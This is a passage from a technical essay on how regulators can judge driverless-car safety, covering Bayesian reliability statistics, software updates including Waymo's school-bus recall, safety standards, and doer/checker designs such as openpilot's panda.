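| 200 million | 98.7% | 89.6% | 49.0% |
| 400 million | 99.9% | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| 600 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The assessors begin 80 percentage points apart and end about one point apart. An inspector's report should dominate the decision at launch but count for little after 600 million clean miles, at least as evidence of the car's fatality rate. As evidence of its injury rate, the report should lose its weight much sooner. With the RAND injury rate in the formula and no injuries on the record, the gap between the same two assessors is under 6 million miles, or about ten days of driving. No large fleet has an injury-free record, but hundreds of injury crashes give an assessor enough data to estimate the rate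 directly.

The result depends less on the goal than on the prior confidence, unless the goal is close to the human rate. If the developers aimed only to be twice as safe as people, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 137 million miles instead of 69 million. The method never supports a claim that the car is safer than its goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing that.

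Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned driving software with simple checkers that use no machine learning. To arrive at a figure like 90%, engineers can then look at earlier systems that passed similar verification and calculate what fraction turned out to have no safety faults. Failure-free simulation can raise the figure. This makes a checker valuable in a way that clean code elsewhere in the stack may not be. Compliance with coding rules deserves credit only if it predicts dangerous faults, which is a question about inspection, not statistics.

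These results assume that nobody has died, that the software never changes, that the roads, weather and traffic stay the same, and that miles are independent of one another. Real fleets break all four assumptions at some point. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) accept that the assumptions of a constant rate and independent miles may not hold in practice, but still regard them as a useful approximation. Software updates are the most obvious difficulty, because it is unclear how many of the miles driven before an update still count.

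### What one death does

Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles and then one of its cars kills someone. Investigators find no design fault. The company blames bad luck, leaves the software unchanged and asks to prove the car's safety with more miles. Zhao and colleagues consider this request. Under their theorem, the assessor who began at 90% confidence would need about 1.5 billion further miles without another death to get back to 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. The fleet in the example would take seven years to drive them.

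This seems out of proportion, but it happens because the worst case changes after a death. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10^(−15) per mile, since tires and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. Before the death, the least favorable assumption was that a good car only just meets its goal. Afterward, the least favorable assumption is that a good car's fatality rate is right at that floor. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death looks like strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

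The penalty therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. Raising the floor from 10^(−15) to 10^(−12), which is still far safer than any car on the road, cuts the extra distance from 1.5 billion miles to about 850 million. An assessor with evidence about how good such cars can be should use it to set the floor.

The method is just as demanding when there are many deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles of driving, over which Zhao and colleagues would expect 43 deaths. With 43 deaths on record and 90% prior confidence, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim. They defend the difference as in the interest of public safety. It might also be a reason to reserve the method for very clean records and use ordinary estimates once there are dozens of events to count.

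A death reduces the relative importance of prior confidence. The assessor who began at 90% needs 1.56 billion miles in all, and the one who began at 10% needs 1.96 billion. The gap is still about 400 million miles, but it has fallen from most of the skeptic's total to a fifth of it.

### Harms a hundred times rarer

Some of the failures that worry critics of unconventional stacks, such as a fault that disables the brakes or steering of a whole fleet, would be much rarer than an ordinary fatal crash. If such a failure happened a hundred times less often per mile than human drivers kill someone, or about once in 9.2 billion miles, the fleet in the example would have one every 44 years on average.

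To show with 95% confidence that the failure is no more frequent than that, the rule of three requires 27.5 billion miles without one. At 4 million miles a week, this takes more than 130 years. If the engineering goal is again a hundred times better than the limit, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 33 years and one with 10% needs almost 230. No company will run the same software for even 33 years, so for harms this rare, nearly all of an assessor's confidence has to come from the design rather than the record.

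The risk reading of the stack objection is strongest here, but it also creates a difficulty for the objectors. The 33-year figure depends on an assessor being 90% sure, before any driving, that the failure happens less than once in 920 billion miles. Hardly anyone could justify that confidence for a conventional stack either. Strigini's 2021 slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, describe prior claims of the necessary strength as "not commonly believable as of now". In 1993 he and Littlewood had reached a similar conclusion about all complex software, after considering good engineering practice as well as testing. So a regulator who refused every system without proof that such failures are rare enough would refuse the well-engineered ones too. A better stack can still make the failure less likely, but objectors have to argue from that comparison rather than from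 a standard of proof that nobody meets.

Strigini suggests asking a more modest question. To decide whether the cars may operate next year, a regulator needs to know the chance of getting through that year without a disaster, not the fatality rate over the life of the model. If an assessor is 90% confident that the design makes disasters extremely rare, and the cars have operated for some time without one, the chance of avoiding one over the next period is at least about 94%, even if that period contains five times as much driving. After one safe car-year, the company could add five more, and after six safe car-years it could add thirty. The fleet can grow quickly while the risk at each step stays limited, and the company bears the cost if it has to ground its cars.

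### Failures that many cars share

Growing the fleet this way works only if each additional mile is a fresh test. The clearest exception is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many vehicles fail at the same time. If a program mishandled the date on February 29, a thousand cars driving all through January would add millions of clean miles to the record without testing the fault. On February 29, all thousand cars would encounter it at once.

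For such a fault, time in service matters more than miles driven. If a fleet-wide failure has a fixed probability of occurring each week, the rule of three applies to weeks. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% a week takes about 300 weeks without one, or nearly six years, and a fleet ten times larger would take just as long. With a hundred times as many cars, a company could drive the 27.5 billion miles in about 16 months, but that driving would cover only one or two winters.

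Common-cause failures also change the comparison with human drivers. Over the 200 million or so miles that the example fleet drives in a year, human drivers would kill two or three people, in separate crashes. A failure that killed 70 people once in 30 years would cause about as many deaths on average. The driverless fleet could therefore kill nobody for 29 years and still be no safer than the people it replaced. Human drivers also share hazards, such as ice, but a faulty software update can reach every car in a driverless fleet overnight.

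A second channel in the software does not necessarily remove the problem. If a driving model and its checker each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the two may depend on the same cameras or the same map, or tend to fail in the same situations. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low rates. Testers would have to wait for the double failure whose rarity they were trying to prove. Strigini makes the same point about cars with several sensors and safety monitors. These clearly reduce the risk, but nobody knows how often a situation that defeats one part will also defeat another.

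*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyzes the case where an assessor suspects that the tests are not independent. It adds a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure probability, failures come in clusters with long stretches between them. A clean record could then mean that the system is safe, or the testing may have fallen between clusters.

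More clean miles do not show whether a system is safe or its failures just come in clusters. One of Salako and Zhao's examples is a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. If the assessor also gives a 10% chance that its failures cluster, their formula caps the worst-case confidence at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, however many tests the system passes. The problem is worse for driving software, which nobody expects to be free of faults. A long enough run without a death eventually lowers the worst-case confidence, because even a good car should have had a fatal crash by then, and the unbroken record starts to look like a result of clustering. A few isolated failures would help by giving evidence that failures do not cluster.

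If a car is meant to be a hundred times better than human drivers, this reversal becomes severe only after billions of miles, so it is no reason to distrust a record of a few hundred million. The cap matters sooner, because an assessor who takes common-cause failure seriously cannot rule it out by counting miles and has to look at how the cars depend on shared software, maps and networks.

### What a total leaves out

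The statistical methods also require data on what kind of failures occurred. In an August 2026 paper on safety monitors, Salako and Muhammad found that cautious estimates from coarse data can be too optimistic. The error is zero when no failures are on record, because there are no details to leave out, but it can be enormous after one failure.

Suppose an assessor accepts that a good monitor fails very rarely, but has no evidence about how its failures divide between braking for nothing and missing real hazards. A good monitor might then never brake for nothing. If the log contains one false alarm, in the worst case only a bad monitor could have produced it. The assessor's worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Another assessor, whose log records only "a failure", would calculate a finite number of successes that restores confidence. Both assume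 the worst case, and the second is more optimistic only because the log omits the type of failure.

The effect is less extreme if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Even so, in one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor using the detailed log needs about 10 trillion further successes after a failure, a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. If a log lacks the detail, they propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures and keeping the lowest confidence.

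These figures are illustrative and do not carry over to a taxi fleet. A crash total also mixes different failures. A taxi that another driver hits from behind and a taxi that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect each add one to the count, but they should affect an assessor's confidence in the software very differently. Before any failures occur, a regulator who intends to rely on the record should therefore require the company to report what each one was.

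### Whose confidence?

An obvious objection is that prior confidence is a matter of opinion. A company's engineers may say 90% and its critics 10%, and no experiment can show which figure was right. If the result depends on whose figure is used, the formula may only make a personal judgment look like a measurement.

In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly in response to this problem. They agreed that the probabilities are subjective, but thought expert judgment was unavoidable because no assessor is ever certain that a safety claim is true. Their example was the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts examined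 the development process, the tests and the code, and could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted a figure of once in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could back up the software. Extensive testing later supported that figure. But nobody had stated how confident the assessors were or needed to be, which left the judgment just as subjective and made it harder for outsiders to challenge.

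Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to give even one or two points on a distribution, so the method uses only one and assumes the worst about the rest. The result can be very pessimistic. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of doubt is about a system that always fails. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, and almost all of it comes from that doubt.

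The rule of three leaves out prior confidence, but that does not avoid the problem. In practice, a regulator who applies it demands about as much driving (275 million miles) as one who uses the conservative method and starts out 50% confident that the stack has met its goal (273 million). The two kinds of confidence still differ in meaning, since RAND's describes how surprising the record would be from a dangerous car, while the Bayesian kind describes how probable it is that the car is safe.

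Taking the worst case protects the public from whatever the assessor left unsaid, but not from a wrong figure. A company that talks a regulator into 90% on weak evidence needs about 400 million fewer miles of driving as proof. Salako and Muhammad recommend using recognized procedures to question experts and repeating the calculation across the range of defensible figures. A cautious regulator could also use the critics' figure. The example fleet would need two more years to satisfy a skeptic at 10% than an optimist at 90%, and roughly another year to satisfy a skeptic at 1%. Only a critic who puts the chance at exactly zero can never be satisfied, and that critic's objection does not rest on evidence about how often the car will kill people.

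## Whether the record still holds after a software update

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million driverless miles on many software releases, most of which they no longer run. Someone who books a taxi next month may ride with a version that had not yet driven on public roads when the company published that figure. The statistics so far are based on the assumption that the software never changes. An update that improves the driving overall can still cause a regression, a fault in something that worked before, so miles driven on older versions should not count in full. But an update does not create an entirely new system, so the company does not have to start its record again with every update, several times a year.

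### The school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's taxis were stopping for such buses but then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause to NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus, and moved the taxi on.

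This was a regression by Waymo's account, since the behavior "only manifested" with the August release. Waymo had changed its prediction software, but the failure came from a feature already in the cars.

The release was in wide use by mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. It found the cause in October and sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars in stages between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to the crash record. NHTSA's notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal investigation on October 17 in response to news coverage of a taxi in Atlanta.

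Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a November 20 letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, a taxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

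Those five violations do not prove that the correction failed, because all 19 violations happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not get the new software until November 17. But on December 1 a taxi passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, a district official told Fox Business in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*.

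That is five more violations in about eight weeks. With two weeks excluded for the holidays, the earlier rate would have produced about nine or ten. Even at that rate, there would be about a one in twelve chance of seeing five or fewer. The correction probably helped, but violations continued.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, an empty taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB's investigation (HWY26FH007), which also covers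 similar incidents in Austin, was still open in September 2026, with no finding on the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public, but if it includes Austin's first 19, at least 20 incidents came later. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. NHTSA has not yet found a cause for the later incidents, so it is unclear whether Waymo's correction was incomplete or the cars had other faults.

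Human drivers in Austin also pass school buses illegally, a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. But nobody has published how many stopped buses human drivers or Waymo vehicles encountered, so these counts cannot show which is more likely to pass one illegally.

### How soon a crash record would reveal a bad update

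The crash record would reveal some bad updates quickly. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in 2025. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is one or two injury crashes a week. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would raise the number to seven or eight, and the company should notice within a few weeks.

Fatal crashes are too rare to measure one release's risk of death before the next release replaces it. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, and human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. A release with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of causing no deaths in that time. An assessor therefore has to rely partly on miles that older versions drove to judge a new version's risk of death.

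### How many of the old miles count

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of the same system. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance needed to raise an assessor's prior confidence of 90% to 95%. The company then releases a new version, and the assessor must judge how confident to be that it is no worse than the old one.

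If the assessor is certain, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

The last figure seems absurd, because an assessor who discarded the old record and assessed the new version from scratch, again with 90% prior confidence, would need only 69 million miles. To see why the method requires more, let θ again be the assessor's prior confidence in the old version, and φ their confidence that the new one is no worse. The least favorable assumptions leave three possibilities.

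| Possibility | Probability before any driving | If φ is 99% | If φ is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions only just meet the goal | θ + φ − 1 | 89% | 70% |
| Both versions are slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − θ | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 1 − φ | 1% | 20% |

A clean record on the old version is evidence against both versions being bad, but not against a bad new version following a nearly perfect old one, because a nearly perfect version would also have had a clean record. Only miles driven on the new version can rule that out. When φ is 80%, the starting probability of that case is 20%, twice the total doubt in the fresh assessment.

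The fresh assessment needs fewer miles only because it starts with 90% confidence in the new version itself. The beliefs in the two-version calculation support only 70% confidence, and a fresh assessment starting from 70% would need about 194 million miles. The old record therefore saves only about 20 million miles. With 99% confidence in the update, it saves about 60 million of the 79 million miles the new version would otherwise need. An assessor with good grounds for 90% confidence in the new version itself should use that belief too.

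Under these assumptions, a very long clean record on the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, by making it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that this happens because the assessor's belief is too weak. An assessor can believe that new versions are usually at least as good as old ones without believing that this one would match a nearly perfect old version.

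Engineers can sometimes justify a stronger belief. If the only change is an added independent safety monitor that can override the rest of the system, the new version should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Extra miles on the old version then keep helping, up to a limit. If engineers are 99% confident that the update is this kind of improvement, a long enough old record could make new miles unnecessary, but at 80% confidence the new version would still need about 144 million miles, however long the old record was.

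For a car, this argument works only if the monitor's interventions are safe, since unnecessary braking can cause a crash. The argument does not apply to a retrained driving model, which may fail in situations the old one handled well.

*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) starts instead from the assessor's prior confidence that a design has no faults. They find that operating experience from before a change can add substantially to confidence in the new version, especially while that version has little experience of its own. The benefit is limited and depends on how strongly analysis supports the claim that the change did no harm. The method is probably more useful for a simple checker, which might really have no faults, than for the model the checker monitors.

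Doubts can also build up over a series of updates. An assessor who is 99% confident in each of 20 updates may be only 80% confident that the latest version is no worse than the first. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, 99% confidence corresponds to about five weeks of driving, and 80% to about ten months.

### Koopman's argument from many updates

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, discussed this problem in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*. He agreed that the latest update might have made a company's cars far more dangerous than human drivers without anyone knowing. But he thought a company that had driven a billion miles with 10, 20 or 50 mishaps, changing its software throughout, might credibly argue that its record also reflects how well it controls changes.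 Waymo had driven some 25 or 30 million miles at the time, which he said was nowhere near enough to make that argument.

On this view, the record measures how well the company develops its updates, tests them before release and monitors them afterward. If that process has produced safe versions many times, the next one will probably be safe too. Koopman was discussing deaths, and Waymo still has too few to support the argument about them, but its injury crashes, about 183 so far, are enough to support a similar argument about injuries.

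A self-driving system's average safety record can be good even if an occasional update is disastrous. If a company has released 50 updates and none was disastrous, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of its updates are disastrous. At one update a month, releasing 50 would take more than four years. Driving more miles on each version would help establish whether that version was safe, but would not increase the number of updates in the sample.

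The argument works best when the company keeps the same process and makes updates of a similar kind and size, and it fails when the next change is unlike the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues give examples of changes that could alter the failure rate: a new software architecture, a thoroughly retrained learned component and a move to another country. New sensors or computers could do the same. If a company has safely adjusted a modular stack for years, that is little evidence about what will happen when it switches to an end-to-end model.

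A larger operating domain also exposes the cars to hazards that the old record barely covers. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars over problems with flooded roads and over a fault that, according to NHTSA, could let them enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo's main crash comparison does not include freeways.

The school-bus case is mixed evidence about Waymo's process. The company found the cause within about six weeks of the first known incident and had corrected every car within two months, before anyone was hurt. But its tests had not stopped the release, and incidents continued after the correction. A regulator who relies on Koopman's argument should therefore count traffic violations as well as crashes, because when a process lets dangerous behavior through, luck may be the only reason no one has crashed.

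Companies might also point to steady improvement over many versions. Zhao and colleagues warn against using such trends to judge safety, even when they predict well on average. The latest update may have broken the trend, and nobody would know until the failures began.

### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by trying it on a few cars first. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops Strigini's suggestion that a period of safe driving can justify a certain amount of further driving, called the confidence horizon.

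The horizon is k times the driving already done, where k depends on the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, or so few that they hardly matter over the period. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that no mishap will happen, k is 5 for a prior confidence of 92%, 1 for 82%, and 0.2 for 50%.

A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than one of constant size. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. A fleet that has driven for t years will reach k + 1 times its current total t√(k + 1) years after it started, so its horizon is (√(k + 1) − 1)t years. With k at 5, one year of safe driving justifies about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. If the company doubled its production after five years, the horizon would fall from 7.2 years to 5.8.

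These calculations assume that the software and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues accept that this now holds for cars on public roads only for short periods between upgrades. Earlier miles still count if the company can show that its changes did not reduce safety. The method also assumes no mishaps, and a single one would destroy the accumulated confidence. It is therefore suited to the early months of a service or to rare disasters, but not to ordinary injury crashes in a large fleet.

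A small trial can easily miss a fault like the one in the August release. That release took about four weeks to reach wide use. Suppose 5% of Austin's taxis had run it for those four weeks, and the full fleet would have had 1.5 violations a week. The trial would then have had a 74% chance of producing no violations. A trial in July would have been even less useful, because Austin's schools were closed until August 19. To catch such faults, a trial has to run long enough and include the situations in which they appear.

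### Which stacks make updates easier to check

The difference between 80% and 99% confidence in an update is about nine months of driving, which roughly measures the value of a stack whose updates engineers can check.

Modular design makes an update easier to check because engineers can change only one module and compare its output with the old version's on the same recorded drives. But checking each module separately is not enough. Waymo's new prediction software may have been more accurate overall, and the failure appeared only when another part of the stack acted on its predictions.

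Engineers also keep regression tests, a library of situations that every new version must handle before release. A test in which a bus keeps its stop arm out for a full minute is easy to write once somebody thinks of it. If the software passes 1,000 varied encounters like this, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. That result is useful only if the simulated buses behave enough like real ones to trigger the fault. A company that rewrites its stack loses much of its old record but can keep its test library.

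With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces exactly the same program. This lets an inspector rebuild the software to confirm that the cars are running the version engineers reviewed and tested, and check that two versions differ only where the company says they do.

An end-to-end model loses much of the benefit of modular design. Retraining can change any of the numbers in the network, and nobody can tell from those changes which driving situations they affect. Retraining on the same data may not even produce an identical network, though the company can still verify that its cars run the exact copy it tested. Regression tests still work because they measure how the car drives, however the software is built. But the company needs many more of them, since an update meant to improve merging could also change how the car behaves near a school bus.

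The company can also run the new model in its cars without letting it steer, and compare its planned paths with those of the current version. Zhao and colleagues suggest fast simulated testing, regression tests and safety constraints on training as ways to build confidence that a new version is no worse. But they say no one has yet devised a sound argument that a learned system improves with every update, and that doing so may be impossible.

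A checker that stays the same while the model changes could make updates safer. If it stops nearly all of the model's dangerous commands, the whole car's failure rate might stay roughly constant across versions. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because a retrained model makes different mistakes, which the checker may miss. The company would therefore have to test the model and the checker together after every retraining, even if it had not changed the checker's code.

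## What inspecting the code and design can show

An inspector can find some faults before the car is driven. For example, an engineer who reads the code in January can fix a program that mishandles February 29 before any car fails. Inspection also supplies much of an assessor's prior confidence in the system, which matters more than the crash record for the rarest failures. But a regulator wants to know how the car will drive, so a bad inspection report is evidence of danger only if cars with badly built software also tend to drive badly.

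### What an inspector looks for

Inspectors check timing because a correct command can arrive too late. The main control loop of openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance program, runs 100 times a second, according to *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018). A car at 30 miles an hour moves about five inches between passes, so a single late command does little harm. If the program freezes for half a second, the car travels 22 feet on its last command. Inspectors ask for the longest time each task can take, because an average hides such freezes. They also ask what the car does when a task overruns.

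The longest time a program could take to run is hard to establish in Python, because a Python program sometimes pauses to clear unused data from memory. Fast processors add to the problem because they predict which instructions and data a program will need next, and lose time when the prediction is wrong. In a 2018 talk, *Systems Engineering and the Sins of Software*, Nicholas McGuire said that a company had asked his team to qualify Linux for safety-related use. The task proved impossible because Linux would run on a multi-core processor, which nobody knew how to qualify. Red Hat's Linux was certified in 2025, which suggests that engineers have since solved at least part of this problem.

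Memory errors are mainly a danger in C. A C program can write past the end of a list and overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which might be the car's target speed. C also converts numbers without warning. If a program puts 300 into a space that holds values only up to 255, the stored value becomes 44 and the program keeps running. Python prevents both errors, but often by stopping the program, and a driverless car must stay safe when that happens.

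The inspector also traces what each part depends on. If the main computer and its backup share one power supply, that supply is a single point of failure, because both computers stop if it fails. Drawings that show two computers can make such a design look safer than it is.

Correct source code can still produce a faulty program, because the compiler that translates it into instructions for the processor may contain errors. Inspectors therefore want tool qualification, which is evidence that the compiler and the testing tools are reliable.

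Traceable requirements are meant to prevent omissions. Engineers write down what the car must do, then link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For example, if the requirement to stay stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out were linked to the prediction software, engineers would know to rerun the school-bus tests whenever that software changes. The method doesn't help if nobody thought to write the requirement.

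### The standards behind the checks

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard (second edition, 2018), engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in situations where it could arise, and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. Higher levels require more rigorous and more independent checking.

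A hazard's rating depends heavily on whether a driver could avoid the harm. A hazard with the worst severity and the most frequent exposure gets level B if at least 99% of drivers could control it, and level D if fewer than 90% could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the same software fault from B to D.

For software, ISO 26262 prescribes development methods for each ASIL but sets no failure rate. The figure McGuire gives for level D, one failure in 100 million hours, is a target for random hardware faults, such as a chip wearing out, and not a measured rate. McGuire points out that with 100 million cars on the road, this would mean one failure every hour. A fleet of 950 cars running around the clock would have one about every 12 years. A certificate can justifiably raise an assessor's prior confidence, but by an unspecified amount.

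MISRA C is more detailed. Its 2025 edition has 223 rules, of which 22 are mandatory, 154 required and 47 advisory, according to SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*. Developers may depart from a required rule if they document their reasons. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can look for most violations. ISO 26262 gives static analysis its strongest recommendation at all four levels, according to exida's account of applying MISRA rules to existing code. In that case, the tool's first run produced thousands of warnings.

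ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as perception software that fails to recognize a person pushing a bicycle. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts and extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, for parts that use AI. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) sets out what a company should argue before it deploys an autonomous vehicle and how others can examine the evidence.

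A company presents that argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the British defense laboratory. They build each case from claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them, and look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might not hold. Suppose a company claims that its taxis stop for pedestrians at night and cites 10,000 successful tests. If every test took place on a well-lit street, that is a defeater, and the company must either test on dark streets or narrow the claim.

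Meeting a list of standards doesn't produce such an argument. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) warn against a "checklist" mentality and want companies to develop the argument together with the car. They report that many carmakers write it at the end. A company that collects its evidence first tends to argue for whatever that evidence supports, and they say this bias has already contributed to severe incidents in aviation. A missing argument about a serious hazard should therefore concern a regulator more than a missing certificate.

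### A conventional checker in an unconventional stack

openpilot shows how unconventional software can drive a car from behind a conventional checker. Its developers call it "alpha quality software for research purposes only" on the *openpilot* project page. By 2021 it had about 50,000 lines of code and more than 230 contributors, according to Fontana (2021), in *Self-Driving Cars and Openpilot*. A learned model plans the car's path directly from camera images, as *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) explains, and Python code turns the plan into commands for each make of car.

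In an early inspection of openpilot's code, DESOSA 2020 ran an automatic code checker over 395 files. The checker gave openpilot an A for maintainability but an E for reliability, the lowest grade, because of 14 bugs. Most of the bugs were in tests and debugging tools, and none was in critical core functions, so the E alone is very weak evidence about how the car drives. DESOSA 2020 also found that only a couple of the about twenty programs that make up openpilot had their own unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation.

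The commands then pass through a small device called the panda, which connects openpilot's computer to the car's internal network. The code that enforces the safety rules runs on the panda and is written in C, according to the *openpilot Documentation*. When the panda starts up, it sends nothing to the car. It allows driving commands only after the driver turns on cruise control, and blocks them as soon as the driver brakes or cancels. It also limits how sharply openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake.

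comma, the company behind openpilot, holds this code to a much higher standard than the rest. The documentation for *opendbc*, the project that contains the panda's safety code, lists the checks. A static analyzer looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, an older edition of the rules, and unit tests have to run every line of the safety code. comma also tests the checks themselves by planting violations in the code to see whether the analyzer finds them.

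In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma tells users they may change the driving model, the controls or even the sensors, because none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. It asks them to leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. According to *Safety*, anyone who publishes a version with changed safety code must keep the full set of safety tests, pass them all and give up the openpilot name.

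### Why the guarantee needs a driver

The panda guarantees that the driver can always take over, and that the car will not change course too quickly for the driver to react. Its steering limits allow the car to move at most one meter sideways in 0.9 seconds.

Steering commands that the panda allows could still take a car out of its lane. A car 6 feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has about 3 feet, or 0.9 meters, on each side. At the steering limit, it would reach the line in just under 0.9 seconds. If the sideways acceleration stayed constant, the car would be 4 meters off course and in the next lane after 1.8 seconds. The design relies on a person to notice and correct the steering within about a second.

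The panda also can't protect against openpilot failing to send a command. If the driving model misses a stopped truck, openpilot doesn't send a brake command, and the panda has nothing to block. comma's explanation is that "in a level 2 system, doing nothing is always a safe option". This is true only if the driver brakes. A driverless car traveling at 65 miles an hour toward a stopped truck would crash if it did nothing.

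McGuire makes the same point about driver assistance generally. Engineers can justify using algorithms that nobody knows how to verify, provided they tell the driver not to rely on them and ensure that the system can only move toward a safe state. That justification no longer holds once the car's safety depends on the algorithms, so he calls gradual progress from assistance to autonomy "an illusion of an evolution". An inspector who approved the panda would have good evidence that an attentive driver can overrule openpilot, but almost none that openpilot could drive alone.

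### Checkers for driverless cars

In what engineers call a doer/checker arrangement, one component issues driving commands and another checks them. The doer can be a large neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the checker blocks its dangerous commands, the doer cannot bypass the checker, and the car can respond safely when a command is blocked. An inspector can then concentrate on a few thousand lines of ordinary code.

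A driverless car needs a checker with information about the road, such as one that uses lidar to look for stationary objects in the car's path. A car traveling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 30 miles an hour and a braking rate of 6 meters per second squared, that is 15 meters, plus about 3 meters if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At that speed, the checker brakes if it detects an object within 18 meters. Engineers can test a rule like this very thoroughly, and it works regardless of how the driving model produced its output.

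But the same rule would not have prevented Waymo's school-bus violations, because the road ahead of the taxi was usually clear. To stop the taxi, a checker would have to recognize a school bus, its flashing lights and its stop arm, which in practice requires a learned model. A checker simple enough to verify can prevent many collisions, but not every kind of dangerous driving. A checker that recognizes as much as the driving model will be about as hard to verify.

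The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues divide the checker into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. Roughly, these check whether conditions suit the system, whether its parts are working and whether its next action is acceptable. This division keeps each guard simpler, but the company then has to justify the claim that the three together cover the dangers.
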